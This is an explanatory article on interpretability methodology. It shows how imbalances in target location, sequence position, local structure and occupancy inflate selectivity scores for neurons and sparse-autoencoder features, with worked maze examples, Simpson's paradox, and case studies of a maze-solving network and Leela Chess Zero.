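# Dataset confounds that make neurons and features look selective when they track something else

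## What a claim of selectivity says and what it rests on

Researchers who study artificial neural networks took the term "selectivity" from neuroscience. A neuron is selective for a feature, such as a face or a tilted line, when it responds more strongly to inputs that contain the feature than to inputs that do not. Neurophysiologists began measuring the responses of single neurons early in the twentieth century, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel shared the 1981 Nobel Prize for research that included mapping which visual patterns excite which cells in the visual cortex. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) single out two later reports as influential, one on neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to images and phrases relating to famous people, and one on a neuron in a text-prediction network that responds to sentiment.

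Researchers infer selectivity in the same way in brains and in artificial neural networks. They present inputs with and without some property, find a neuron whose average output is higher for the inputs with it, and conclude that the neuron represents the property. That conclusion can be wrong even when every measurement is accurate, because the two sets of inputs may also differ in something else that the neuron responds to.

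### Units, activations and recordings

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. A neuron is one entry in that list. In image networks, a filter runs over every part of the picture, and researchers treat the grid of results as one channel. They also study directions, which are weighted sums of many neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls all of these "units", along with any other function that turns an input into a single number. That number is the unit's activation. In a brain recording, the unit is usually a cell and the activation is its firing rate.

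Many recent claims concern another kind of unit, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and its activation is its weight in the sum. Researchers turned to these features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

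A probe works from the other end: the researcher names a property first and trains a simple classifier to read it from the activations. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used the common linear form on language models,

p(y | x) = softmax(W h(x) + b),

where h(x) is the list of activations at one layer for the input x, training sets the weights W and b, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the possible labels y. With two labels, a linear probe comes down to one direction, so a researcher can test it for selectivity like any other unit.

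The condition is the property that the researcher wants the unit to represent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the condition "this text is reasoning". For inputs with the condition, they used texts with worked-out chains of reasoning, in one case solutions to hard mathematics problems. For inputs without it, they used general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each corpus, cut them to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), ran them through the model and recorded each SAE feature's highest activation in each text across its tokens. Then they ranked the features by how far apart the two sets of values were and kept the top 100 as candidates.

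Researchers even have to choose how to reduce many activations to one number per input. Harada and Hamada used each neuron's activation at the last token of a sentence, while Leavitt and Morcos averaged a channel's activations over the whole image. Taking the maximum makes the result less sensitive to the length of a text, as Ma and colleagues intended, but a single word can then set the value for the entire text.

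### The usual scores

The simplest selectivity score is the difference of means, m₁ − m₀, where m₁ is the mean activation over the n₁ inputs with the condition and m₀ is the mean over the n₀ inputs without it. This score doesn't account for spread, so a unit with large, erratic outputs can score higher than one with smaller, more reliable outputs.

Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation s:

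d = (m₁ − m₀) / s, with s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2),

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations within the two sets. By convention 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The top 100 features of Ma and colleagues averaged between 0.675 and 1.043, depending on the model, layer and corpus. What d leaves out is the shape of the distributions: a few very high activations can give the same value as a modest rise on every input.

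The area under the ROC curve (AUC) uses only the order of the activations. It is the probability that a randomly drawn input with the condition has a higher activation than a randomly drawn input without it:

AUC = (pairs in which the input with the condition is higher + half the tied pairs) / (n₁ × n₀).

An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. The AUC does not reflect how much higher the activations are or how rare the condition is.

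With more than two conditions, researchers often turn to analysis of variance. For k conditions and N inputs in all, with m the overall mean, it compares the variation between conditions with the variation inside them:

F = [Σ nⱼ(mⱼ − m)² / (k − 1)] / [Σ (nⱼ − 1)sⱼ² / (N − k)].

A large F does not show which conditions differ or in which direction. F also grows with the number of inputs, so a trivial difference can produce a large value. Work on image classifiers often uses a class selectivity index instead. Leavitt and Morcos compute it as the highest class mean minus the mean over the remaining classes, divided by the sum of the two. The index runs from 0 to 1, and they acknowledge that it gives a low value to a unit that carries a little information about many classes.

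A small example shows how the scores relate. Suppose a unit gives 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on five reasoning texts and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five other texts. The means are 5 and 3, so the difference is 2. Each set has a variance of 2.5, so s is about 1.58 and d about 1.26. Of the 25 possible pairs, the reasoning text has the higher value in 19 and the same value in 3, so the AUC is 20.5/25, or 0.82. F is 10/2.5, or 4.

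Some of these scores are unreliable when the condition is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues removed half of the labels for a condition at random and checked whether the score dropped, as it should when the labels get worse. They required a drop for 90% of units, but the difference of means dropped for only about 60%, and the AUC, with the unit's activation as the score, for about 53%. When a condition is rare, removing labels barely changes the difference of means. If a unit outputs 1 on the 100 inputs with the condition and 0 on the 9,900 others, the difference is 1. After 50 of the 100 lose their label, the remaining 50 still average 1 and the other group averages 50/9,950, so the difference falls only to 0.995. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measures that still work for rare conditions, such as the correlation between activations and labels.

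That advice is sound, but it does not solve the problem of mismatched inputs. Every score here, including correlation, is computed from only the activations and the condition labels. If the inputs that meet the condition also differ from the others in some other way, the score includes any effect of that difference on the activations.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The weakest claim is that a unit's activation differs between the two datasets. A score and an estimate of its uncertainty are enough to support this, if the researcher corrects for the number of units tested. The claim applies only to the inputs tested and doesn't explain the difference.

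Saying that the unit tracks the condition is a stronger claim. It means that the unit's activation changes with the condition when other relevant properties of the input stay the same, and that this also holds for inputs outside the original sample. In *Use and usability*, a review of what several fields mean by "representation", Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) let almost any statistical dependence count at the most permissive level, but still require that it not be spurious. They also point out that dependence alone does not determine what a unit represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture. To choose between these interpretations, a researcher needs inputs in which those properties do not occur together. Ma and colleagues accordingly require more of a "genuine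 reasoning feature" than a high score on reasoning text. It must stay inactive on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and it must stay active when the reasoning is reworded.

Tracking also comes in degrees, and a unit can score high on selectivity while tracking a class poorly. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined a unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier, that looks like a detector of Monarch butterflies. Its class selectivity index was 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed Monarchs. But the dataset held 1,241 Monarch images, so those 59 were only about 5% of them, and the unit's activation was exactly zero on 72 others. When Gale and colleagues lowered the threshold to the level that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it showed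 something else. Much of that figure is due to the rarity of Monarchs among the roughly 720,000 images, but the unit is still unusable for finding them. Gale and colleagues conclude that it responds to features that are merely more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

The strongest of the three claims is that the network uses the unit for the condition, meaning that later layers use the unit's activation to do something that depends on the condition. Recordings cannot establish this. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) gives a two-line counterexample.

 

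If a layer holds two independent quantities, M and Z, and the output depends only on the sign of Z, a probe can read M from the layer perfectly even though M has no effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case from research on human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorized the object.

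Evidence that a model uses a neuron or feature has to come from interventions, in which the researcher removes or changes the activation and watches the output. The effects often don't match the selectivity. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compares ten SAE features that respond to particular names, and the three most selective, with ratios of 321, 165 and 80 to 1, had the three smallest effects on the model when removed. Ten features are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a high ratio doesn't establish importance. Harada and Hamada found that changing their concept-selective neurons changed a probe's reading more reliably than it changed the labels the model generated.

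An effect on the output also does not prove that a component tracks what a researcher says it tracks, because a network may well depend on a component that the researcher has named wrongly. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance, meaning that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, the function the component performs.

### What a confound is

A nuisance variable is any property of the input, other than the condition, that may change the unit's activation. It becomes a confound when its distribution differs between the conditions and it also affects the unit. For example, Ma and colleagues note that the word "wait" recurs in written-out reasoning. A feature that responds only to "wait" would have a higher average activation on reasoning texts than on comparison texts that contain the word less often, so it would score as a reasoning feature. This difference would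 disappear if "wait" were equally common in both sets of texts, and if the feature did not respond to "wait", the imbalance would not affect its score.

Four imbalances recur in work on networks and brains. The first is target location, which is where the goal, answer or predicted item lies. If a maze agent is near its goal mostly in mazes with the goal in the upper right corner, a unit that responds to goals in that corner will look selective for nearness. The second is sequence position, which is how far into a text, game or trial the researcher measures the unit. A unit whose activation climbs with every token will appear to detect conclusions, since conclusions come late. The third is local structure, which covers whatever immediately surrounds the point of measurement, such as neighbouring words, walls or pieces. The "wait" feature is an example. The fourth is occupancy, which can mean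 either how often an animal or agent visits a place or whether a square on a board is filled. A chess unit that registers only filled squares will seem to pick out captures, because captures nearly always end on a filled square and other moves end on an empty one.

Collecting more texts reduces sampling noise but does not remove a confound. In the small example above, with five texts on each side, the standard error of the difference is 1, so a difference of 2 could easily be due to chance. With 500 texts on each side and the same spread, the standard error falls to 0.1. If the true difference is zero, the estimate should then be close to zero. But if the difference comes from the word "wait", the estimate will stay close to 2, and the smaller standard error will make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

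The more units researchers search, the more will look selective by chance. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested neurons that supposedly mark a language model's false answers, in a model with 348,160 candidates. At a threshold that one unit in a thousand passes by chance, about 348 would pass even if there were no real effect. Their probes did separate true from false answers, with AUCs from 0.63 to 0.97 depending on the dataset. But when they repeated the selection on resampled data, they got partly different neurons. On average, between 45% and 69% of the neurons chosen in either of two selections were chosen in both. More data would not necessarily fix this, because 19 of the 22 neurons were closely correlated with neurons that were left out, and the method chooses somewhat arbitrarily within such a group. Resampling is useful for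 checking whether a selection is stable, but it can't rule out confounds, because every resample inherits the imbalance of the original corpus.

A unit may also respond to several things at once. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the standard terms, calling a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. For example, a unit might respond to both reasoning and French. If French is equally common in the reasoning texts and the comparison texts, and the two responses add, the difference between the averages reflects only reasoning, though French still adds spread and so lowers d. If the reasoning texts are mostly French and the others mostly English, French becomes a confound, even though the unit does respond to reasoning. Balancing the languages would remove the confound, but the unit would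 still be polysemantic.

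## Why a difference between condition averages misleads

A unit's average activation in a condition depends on how it responds to each kind of input and on the proportion of each kind in the condition. Two conditions can therefore have different averages even if the unit responds to each kind of input the same way in both. Similarly, a country with an old population can have a higher death rate than a country with a young one even if people of the same age are equally likely to die in both.

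### Splitting the gap

Suppose a researcher sorts the inputs into strata by a nuisance variable z, such as which half of a maze contains the goal. Let p₁(z) be the share of inputs with the condition that fall in stratum z, and m₁(z) the unit's mean activation on those inputs. Let p₀(z) and m₀(z) be the same quantities for inputs without the condition. The condition averages are then weighted means:

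M₁ = Σ p₁(z) m₁(z) and M₀ = Σ p₀(z) m₀(z).

Within any one stratum, the following holds exactly:

p₁m₁ − p₀m₀ = ½(p₁ + p₀)(m₁ − m₀) + ½(m₁ + m₀)(p₁ − p₀).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms it, because the mixed products p₁m₀ and p₀m₁ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. Summing over the strata gives

M₁ − M₀ = Σ ½[p₁(z) + p₀(z)][m₁(z) − m₀(z)] + Σ ½[m₁(z) + m₀(z)][p₁(z) − p₀(z)].

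The first sum is the within-stratum effect. It averages the differences between conditions within each stratum, giving larger strata more weight. The second sum is the composition effect, which arises because the conditions contain different mixes of strata. It is zero if the two mixes are the same or if the unit's typical activation is the same in every stratum, so a confound has to be both unbalanced and able to affect the unit.

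The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this decomposition in 1955 for differences between two rates, such as death rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate her formula for a single factor, where the composition effect is called "Gross X" and the within-stratum effect "Residual X". A rate is a mean of zeros and ones, but the algebra works for any weighted mean. Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós (2024), in *Arriaga meets Kitagawa*, applied it to life expectancy at age 35 in Spain, where women's was about 5.4 years higher than men's. More of the women had higher education, which is associated with longer life. But the within-stratum effect, which compares women and men with the same level of education, was about 5.2 years, so by their rounded figures composition accounts for only about 0.2 years.

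Riffe and colleagues point out that the composition effect is meaningful only as a total across strata. In the Spanish data, the term for secondary education is about −5.2 years and the term for higher education about +5.9, each roughly as large as the whole gap. But the individual terms depend on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every activation of a unit changes each stratum's composition term, and the changes cancel in the sum because the shares in each condition add up to 1. The stratum with the largest term therefore can't be assumed to be the source of the confound.

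The choice of weights also matters if the unit's response to the condition differs between strata. The formula above uses the average of the two mixes. Kitagawa also gave a version with a third term for the interaction between differences in response and in mix. Suppose a unit's response differs between the conditions by 0.4 in one stratum and not at all in the others, and that stratum makes up 80% of one condition and 30% of the other. The within-stratum effect is 0.32 with the first condition's shares as weights, 0.12 with the second's and 0.22 with their average. All three are valid, but a researcher who reports one should also report the strata.

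### A unit that responds only to location

Imagine an agent trained to find a goal in a maze, and a unit that a researcher suspects of signalling that the goal is near. In condition A the goal is near and in condition B it is far. In fact the unit outputs 1.0 when the goal is in the upper half of the maze and 0.2 when it is in the lower half, whatever the condition. The goal happens to be in the upper half in 80% of the A mazes and 30% of the B mazes. The averages are

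A: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84
B: 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

The two conditions give identical activations within each half of the maze, so the within-stratum effect is zero. The composition effect is 1.0 × (0.8 − 0.3) + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.7) = 0.40, which is the whole difference between the condition averages.

The usual scores look strong. The standard deviations are 0.32 in A and about 0.37 in B, so Cohen's d is about 1.16, well above the conventional threshold of 0.8 for a large effect. Across all pairs of one A maze and one B maze, the A maze has the higher activation in 56% and the two are equal in 38%. Counting each tie as half, the area under the ROC curve is 0.56 + 0.19, or 0.75.

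Without noise, d does not depend on how strongly the unit responds to location. A unit that output 0.21 for the upper half and 0.20 for the lower half would also have a d of 1.16, because the gap and the spread shrink by the same factor. In that case, d measures only how unbalanced the mazes are. Noise lowers d, but not by much. If the activations in each half vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, d is still about 0.88.

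### Reversals and Simpson's paradox

An imbalance can also hide a real response. Suppose the unit responds 0.1 more strongly in A than in B, whichever half of the maze the goal is in. Suppose also that the goal is in the upper half in 20% of the A mazes and 70% of the B mazes. The averages are now 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.46 for A and 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 for B, so the researcher would conclude that the unit responds more strongly to B. The within-stratum effect of +0.10 and the composition effect of −0.40 add up to the observed difference of −0.30.

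A smaller imbalance can also mislead. Moving the goal from the lower half to the upper half adds 0.8 to the activation, so an imbalance of 12.5 percentage points can cancel a true response of 0.1. A larger imbalance in the same direction reverses the sign of the measured difference.

If the imbalance favours A, the same response looks far too large. In the last row of the table, the true response is 0.1 and the percentages are the original 80% and 30%, so the gap is five times its true size.

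| Response to the condition | Goal in upper half (A, B) | Average activation (A, B) | Within-stratum effect | Composition effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 30% | 0.84, 0.44 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 0.1 higher in A | 20%, 70% | 0.46, 0.76 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 higher in A | 80%, 30% | 0.94, 0.44 | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.50 |

All three cases are forms of Simpson's paradox, named after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although Karl Pearson and George Yule had described the phenomenon around 1900. In Simpson's own example, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated ones, yet the treatment goes with a higher recovery rate among men (61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%). The overall rates are equal because men, who recover more often, make up a smaller share of the treated patients (13 of 40) than of the untreated ones (7 of 12).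 The first row of the table is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) calls "Yule's association paradox", in which an association exists in the whole population but in none of its parts. The second row is an "association reversal", and the third is an "amalgamation paradox", in which the overall association is stronger than the association in any part. The third form is the most general and probably the most worrying in practice, since a researcher who finds some real response within a stratum may take it as confirmation of the whole gap.

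The reversal can't happen if the condition and the nuisance variable are uncorrelated, because p₁(z) then equals p₀(z) in every stratum and the composition effect vanishes. Matched datasets aim for this balance. It protects the difference of means, but the nuisance variable can still affect some other scores. Suppose the goal is in the upper half in 50% of both conditions, the unit responds 0.1 more in A, and the noise within each half has a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference of means is then 0.10, as it should be, and d is 1.0 within each half. But over all mazes d is only about 0.24, because the goal's location adds to the spread.

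A researcher cannot tell from the data alone which variables to stratify by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Simpson's patients with a case in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. To find the total effect of the pills, a researcher should not hold pregnancy fixed, because it is one of the routes by which the pills act. Yet the two causal structures can produce the same data. Similarly, a researcher who tests whether a network unit responds to French text and stratifies by the share of French words will find hardly any difference left, because the stratification has removed most of what makes a text French. Whether a variable counts as a nuisance depends on what the researcher's claim means, and the researcher has to defend that choice on grounds other than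 the activations.

### More data and more units

A larger sample only makes the false result look more certain, as with the word "wait". The location unit's gap of 0.40 is 3.7 standard errors from zero with 20 mazes per condition, and about 82 standard errors from zero with 10,000 mazes per condition.

Large datasets also make small imbalances statistically significant. If the goal is in the upper half in 51% of the A mazes and 49% of the B mazes, the gap is only 0.016. Nobody would notice this gap with 100 mazes per condition, but with 10,000 it is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which passes the usual 5% threshold. Researchers who work with large corpora should expect many significant differences from imbalances too small to see when browsing the texts, and they should judge a unit by the size of its response within strata.

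Searching through many units makes the problem worse. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes a typical search.

 

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) averaged each SAE feature's activation over model-generated text, compared one pool of samples with two others, and kept the top 50 of 16,000 to 65,000 features, depending on the model. If the confound is balanced in the second comparison pool, averaging the two contrasts reduces the false gap but does not remove it.

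Suppose the maze agent has 10,000 units. Fifty respond to the condition by 0.2, three hundred respond to location by 0.8, and the rest respond to neither. With the 80% and 30% imbalance, each location unit has a gap of 0.40 and each condition unit a gap of 0.20. If the researcher ranks units by gap, the top 100 are all location units, and the condition units start at rank 301. In general, a confound adds to a unit's gap the unit's response to the confound multiplied by the imbalance. If a wall stands beside the agent in 60% of the A mazes and 50% of the B mazes, a unit that responds to the wall by 0.8 gets a gap of only 0.08. The top of the ranking therefore fills with units that respond strongly to a confound with a large imbalance. These units will also respond alike, which a researcher could easily mistake for corroboration.

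Ranking by d changes the order but doesn't solve the problem. If every unit's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the location units score about 0.88 and the condition units about 0.67.

Corrections for testing many units address a different error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in them. The researchers had not corrected for the number of regions tested. The paper repeats the exercise on a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Across 300 film-review sentences, some components of its activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% level. A standard correction would remove these results, but not effects that are larger than chance and no larger than in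 a network with random weights. Ruling those out requires an untrained network as a baseline.

A correction for multiple comparisons limits how many selected units have no real association with the label, but it doesn't exclude units that are associated with the label through a confound. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, screened 512 SAE features of a small language model for sentiment and selected 129 with a procedure that aims to keep false discoveries to 10%. If the positive texts in such a dataset were longer than the negative ones, a feature that tracked length could pass the screen without any statistical error, so passing would not show that the feature tracks sentiment.

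Testing the selected units on fresh data catches lucky picks, but it has the same limitation as resampling. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found that the top tokens of its first twelve "most selective" features occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text, and then required at least 60 occurrences before scoring a candidate. It also chose each feature's concept on one part of the data and tested it on another. But held-out texts usually come from the same corpus and inherit its imbalance, so the location unit's false gap of 0.40 would appear to replicate.

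Composition can dominate the scores in real models too. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied features in four pairs of a language model and a sparse autoencoder, using prompts from eleven tasks. They sorted the prompts into strata by task, correct answer and length in tokens. When they fitted a linear probe to all of a task's prompts together, differences in answer and length between strata accounted for most of the probe's coefficient in the median case. They therefore defined every quantity within a stratum. This left few prompts to compare, since no stratum in their evaluation data held more than eleven.

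### Plotting the distributions by stratum

A plot of all the activations shows details that two averages leave out. The location unit's activations form spikes at 0.2 and 1.0 in both conditions, but 80% of the A mazes are at 1.0, compared with 30% of the B mazes. If the unit responded to the condition in every maze, the spikes would be at different values in the two conditions. A researcher who saw this plot would ask what separates the two spikes, and would have a good chance of finding that it is the location.

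Real activations are noisier. If the noise within each half is roughly bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 0.4 or more, the two spikes merge into a single hump. Condition A then looks like a shifted version of condition B, although d is still about 0.76. Plotting the upper and lower halves in separate panels solves this, because the distributions for A and B lie on top of each other within each half.

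The panels also show responses that a single number combining the within-stratum differences can hide. A unit might respond more in A when the goal is in the upper half and less in A when it is in the lower half. These differences can cancel when summed, so the unit appears unaffected by the condition even though it responds to it in both halves. The whole effect may also come from one stratum, in which case the claim should be about that stratum only.

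Plotting the whole range of activations matters because the highest ones can show no sign of a confound. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small image network to classify squares, ovals and hearts. In part of the training images, they put squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images that most activated the output unit for "square" were all large squares, with no apparent preference for the left. Among six images drawn at random from around an output of zero, three were other shapes on the left. Although six images are only an illustration, they show why top examples, the usual evidence for what a unit detects, are a poor test for a confound. At the top of the range, a strong response to shape can hide a weaker response to position that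 is still visible in the middle.

Stratified plots can still mislead because the researcher can split only by recorded variables, and the composition effect of any other variable stays inside the apparent within-stratum effect. Coarse strata cause the same problem. Suppose a unit's activation rises with the height of the goal and, within the upper-half stratum, averages 0.625 in the lower part and 0.875 in the upper part. If 80% of the upper-half goals in A are in the upper part, against 20% in B, the stratum averages are 0.825 for A and 0.675 for B. The difference of 0.15 is due to location, even though it looks like a response to the condition.

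Finer strata reduce this error, but they contain fewer inputs, and some will contain inputs from only one condition. Each panel should therefore show how many inputs it has from A and from B. If the goal were in the upper half in every A maze and in no B maze, m₀(upper) and m₁(lower) would not exist, and the researcher could not compute the decomposition. Reweighting the recorded activations could not separate the response to the condition from the response to location. That would require new mazes, with the goal in the upper half in some and the lower half in others under each condition.

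## When the target sits in different places in each condition

A network that moves through a space or picks a point in it has to encode where things are. Many of its units therefore respond to the target's location or to the direction of the next step towards it. If either differs between the two conditions, these units will separate the conditions, whatever the conditions were meant to compare.

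### A maze network trained with the goal in one corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese through mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, searched the maze-solving network for units that represent the cheese. They examined a layer about halfway through, which has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. They moved the cheese while keeping the maze the same, and found 11 channels where the high activations moved with it. This is a good comparison because the unchanged walls can't explain the change in activations. But the researchers picked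 the channels by eye, without a score or a threshold, so another observer might have picked a few more or fewer.

They then replaced the activations of the 11 channels with activations from a different maze. The network's most likely action at a fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the location of the cheese, the second figure should have been near zero, so they probably carry other information too.

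The 11 channels contain 2,816 activations, each of which responds mainly to cheese in one part of the maze, so they can look falsely selective like the location unit in the earlier example. Even if a researcher samples mazes at random, the cheese's typical location can differ between conditions because of how the conditions are defined. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork between the cheese and the corner, Mini and colleagues used three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the upper right corner, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach it. A researcher who compares the mazes that the mouse solves with those it fails is therefore also comparing mazes with the cheese in different places, and units that encode the cheese's location will look as if they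 predict success.

A later analysis of the same network examined its last convolutional layer, where some channels indicate a direction. It used two mazes that differ in a single wall, so that the route to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other, plus rotated copies, for a total of eight. The activations of channel 121, summed over its grid, exceeded 35 in the two mazes where the route led up and were at most 10.4 in the other six. In random mazes with the cheese in the training region, a sum above 30 almost always meant that the route led up. Channel 73 behaved the same way for routes that led right.

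The analysis used mazes in which the cheese could be anywhere and the mouse stood at a fork, with one path leading to the cheese and another to the upper right corner. It kept only those in which channel 73 had a sum above 30. When the cheese was in the training region, the path to the right led to the cheese in 98% of these mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, that path led to the cheese in only 33% and to the corner in the other 67%. The mouse went right in 98% of mazes in both cases. The channel therefore predicts the mouse's move well, but it reliably indicates the path to the cheese only when the cheese is near the corner.

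The drop from 98% to 33% may overstate the effect of moving the cheese. With the cheese in the training region, the forks were on average closer to both the cheese and the corner, and the analysis did not control for this. An intervention gives some independent support. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the lower right corner, where a signal to go up is seldom useful, the mouse found the cheese 52% of the time with channel 121 set to zero, up from 40% without the change.

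In the training mazes, a unit that tracks the way to the corner can look like one that tracks the way to the cheese. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one route between any two squares, and the routes to the cheese and the corner are the same until they fork. If the cheese is near the corner, the next step towards each is the same from most squares. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 positions of the mouse. The next step towards the cheese is up in 400 of them, the next step towards the corner is up in 400, and both are up in 380. A unit that outputs 1 when the next step towards the corner is up, and 0 otherwise, averages 380/400, or 0.95, when the next step towards the cheese is up, and 20/600, or about 0.03, when it isn't. The gap is about 0.92. A unit that tracked the cheese in the same way would have a gap of 1, and with noisy activations the researcher could easily mistake one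 for the other.

In the 40 positions where the two directions disagree, the corner unit outputs 0 when the path to the cheese leads up and 1 when it doesn't, so its gap there is −1. The two explanations predict different outputs only in these positions, and a random sample of training mazes contains few of them.

The dataset also needs forks with the cheese far from the corner, some with the cheese up and the corner to the right and some the other way round. When the cheese was in the training region, channel 73 pointed to it at almost every fork, so a researcher who used only those mazes would have concluded that it tracks the direction of the cheese. Mazes without cheese are useful too, because a channel that still indicates the way to the corner in them can't be responding to the cheese.

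### Future moves on a chessboard

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, represents future moves when it chooses the next one. The targets are the squares on which pieces will land. The network is a transformer, which keeps a separate list of activations for each item in its input, here each of the 64 squares. The researchers measured how much the output depends on each square's activations rather than comparing average activations, but a similar confound is possible because the squares of future moves may differ from other squares in ways that have nothing to do with the future.

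They used about 22,500 puzzles with a single winning line that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. They counted every move by either player, so the third move is the starting player's second. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original board, replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. Researchers call this method activation patching. (The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

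At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the landing squares of the first and third moves and the square they had changed, then found the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Averaged across puzzles, this effect was 0.55, enough to take 50% down to about 37%.

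Taking the largest effect among the 61 squares makes the test strict. Most squares matter little in a given puzzle, so the average would be much easier to exceed. Noise also tends to inflate the largest of 61 values, whereas the third-move square is fixed by definition and not selected for its effect. Noise alone seems unlikely to explain the difference between 1.88 and 0.55.

The test doesn't rule out that third-move squares are unusual for other reasons. A powerful piece can often reach them, they may be close to the opponent's king, and several pieces may attack or defend them. If the network marks every square from which a rook could give check, patching such a square could have a large effect even though the network represents no sequence of moves. The comparison with the largest effect controls for this only if the position contains another square of the same kind.

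A better comparison would be a matched square that the same piece can reach, at the same distance from the opponent's king and from the landing square of the first move, with the same number of attackers and defenders. If patching it had nearly the same effect, the attack pattern would be enough to explain the result. If the effect was much smaller, the case for future moves would be stronger. Jenner and colleagues did not include this comparison, and many puzzles may have no good match, since only one line wins. The matching should also not require the square to deliver checkmate, because that is part of what defines the third move.

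The landing squares can also coincide. The player often sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it, so the first and second moves land on the same square. This happened in 47% of the original puzzles and in 83% of those left after Jenner and colleagues removed the easy ones. When the squares match, patching cannot separate the effects of the two moves. The researchers kept these puzzles in their main results, but also reported results separately for puzzles with matching and different squares. Most effects were weaker but similar in kind when the squares differed.

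The exception concerns an attention head, a component that copies information between squares. In the full set, cutting this head's one link from the third move's landing square to the first move's usually did more damage than cutting its other 4,095 links together. In the 17% of puzzles where the first two landing squares differ, cutting the other links did more damage, so the overall result for this head holds only for the 83% where they coincide.

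Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The third-move square had the largest effect when only the first two moves shared a square, a smaller one when all three squares differed, and the smallest when the second and third moves shared a square. This ranking excludes puzzles in which the first and third moves land on the same square, because patching can't tell the two apart. The head described above was more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, and a different head was more important in the others. A single average for "look-ahead" therefore combines several effects and depends on the mix of puzzles.

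Cruz also ran a test that comes close to using a matched square. From about 4 million puzzles, Cruz selected some 600 in which the network splits its probability between two good lines. The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares, neither line's third move lands where its second did, and the main line does not end in checkmate. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. If the square were only important in general, there would be little reason to expect patching it to favour the other line.

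However, each group in Cruz's plotted results has only 36 to 111 puzzles, and the selection rules do not match the squares for distance or attack status.

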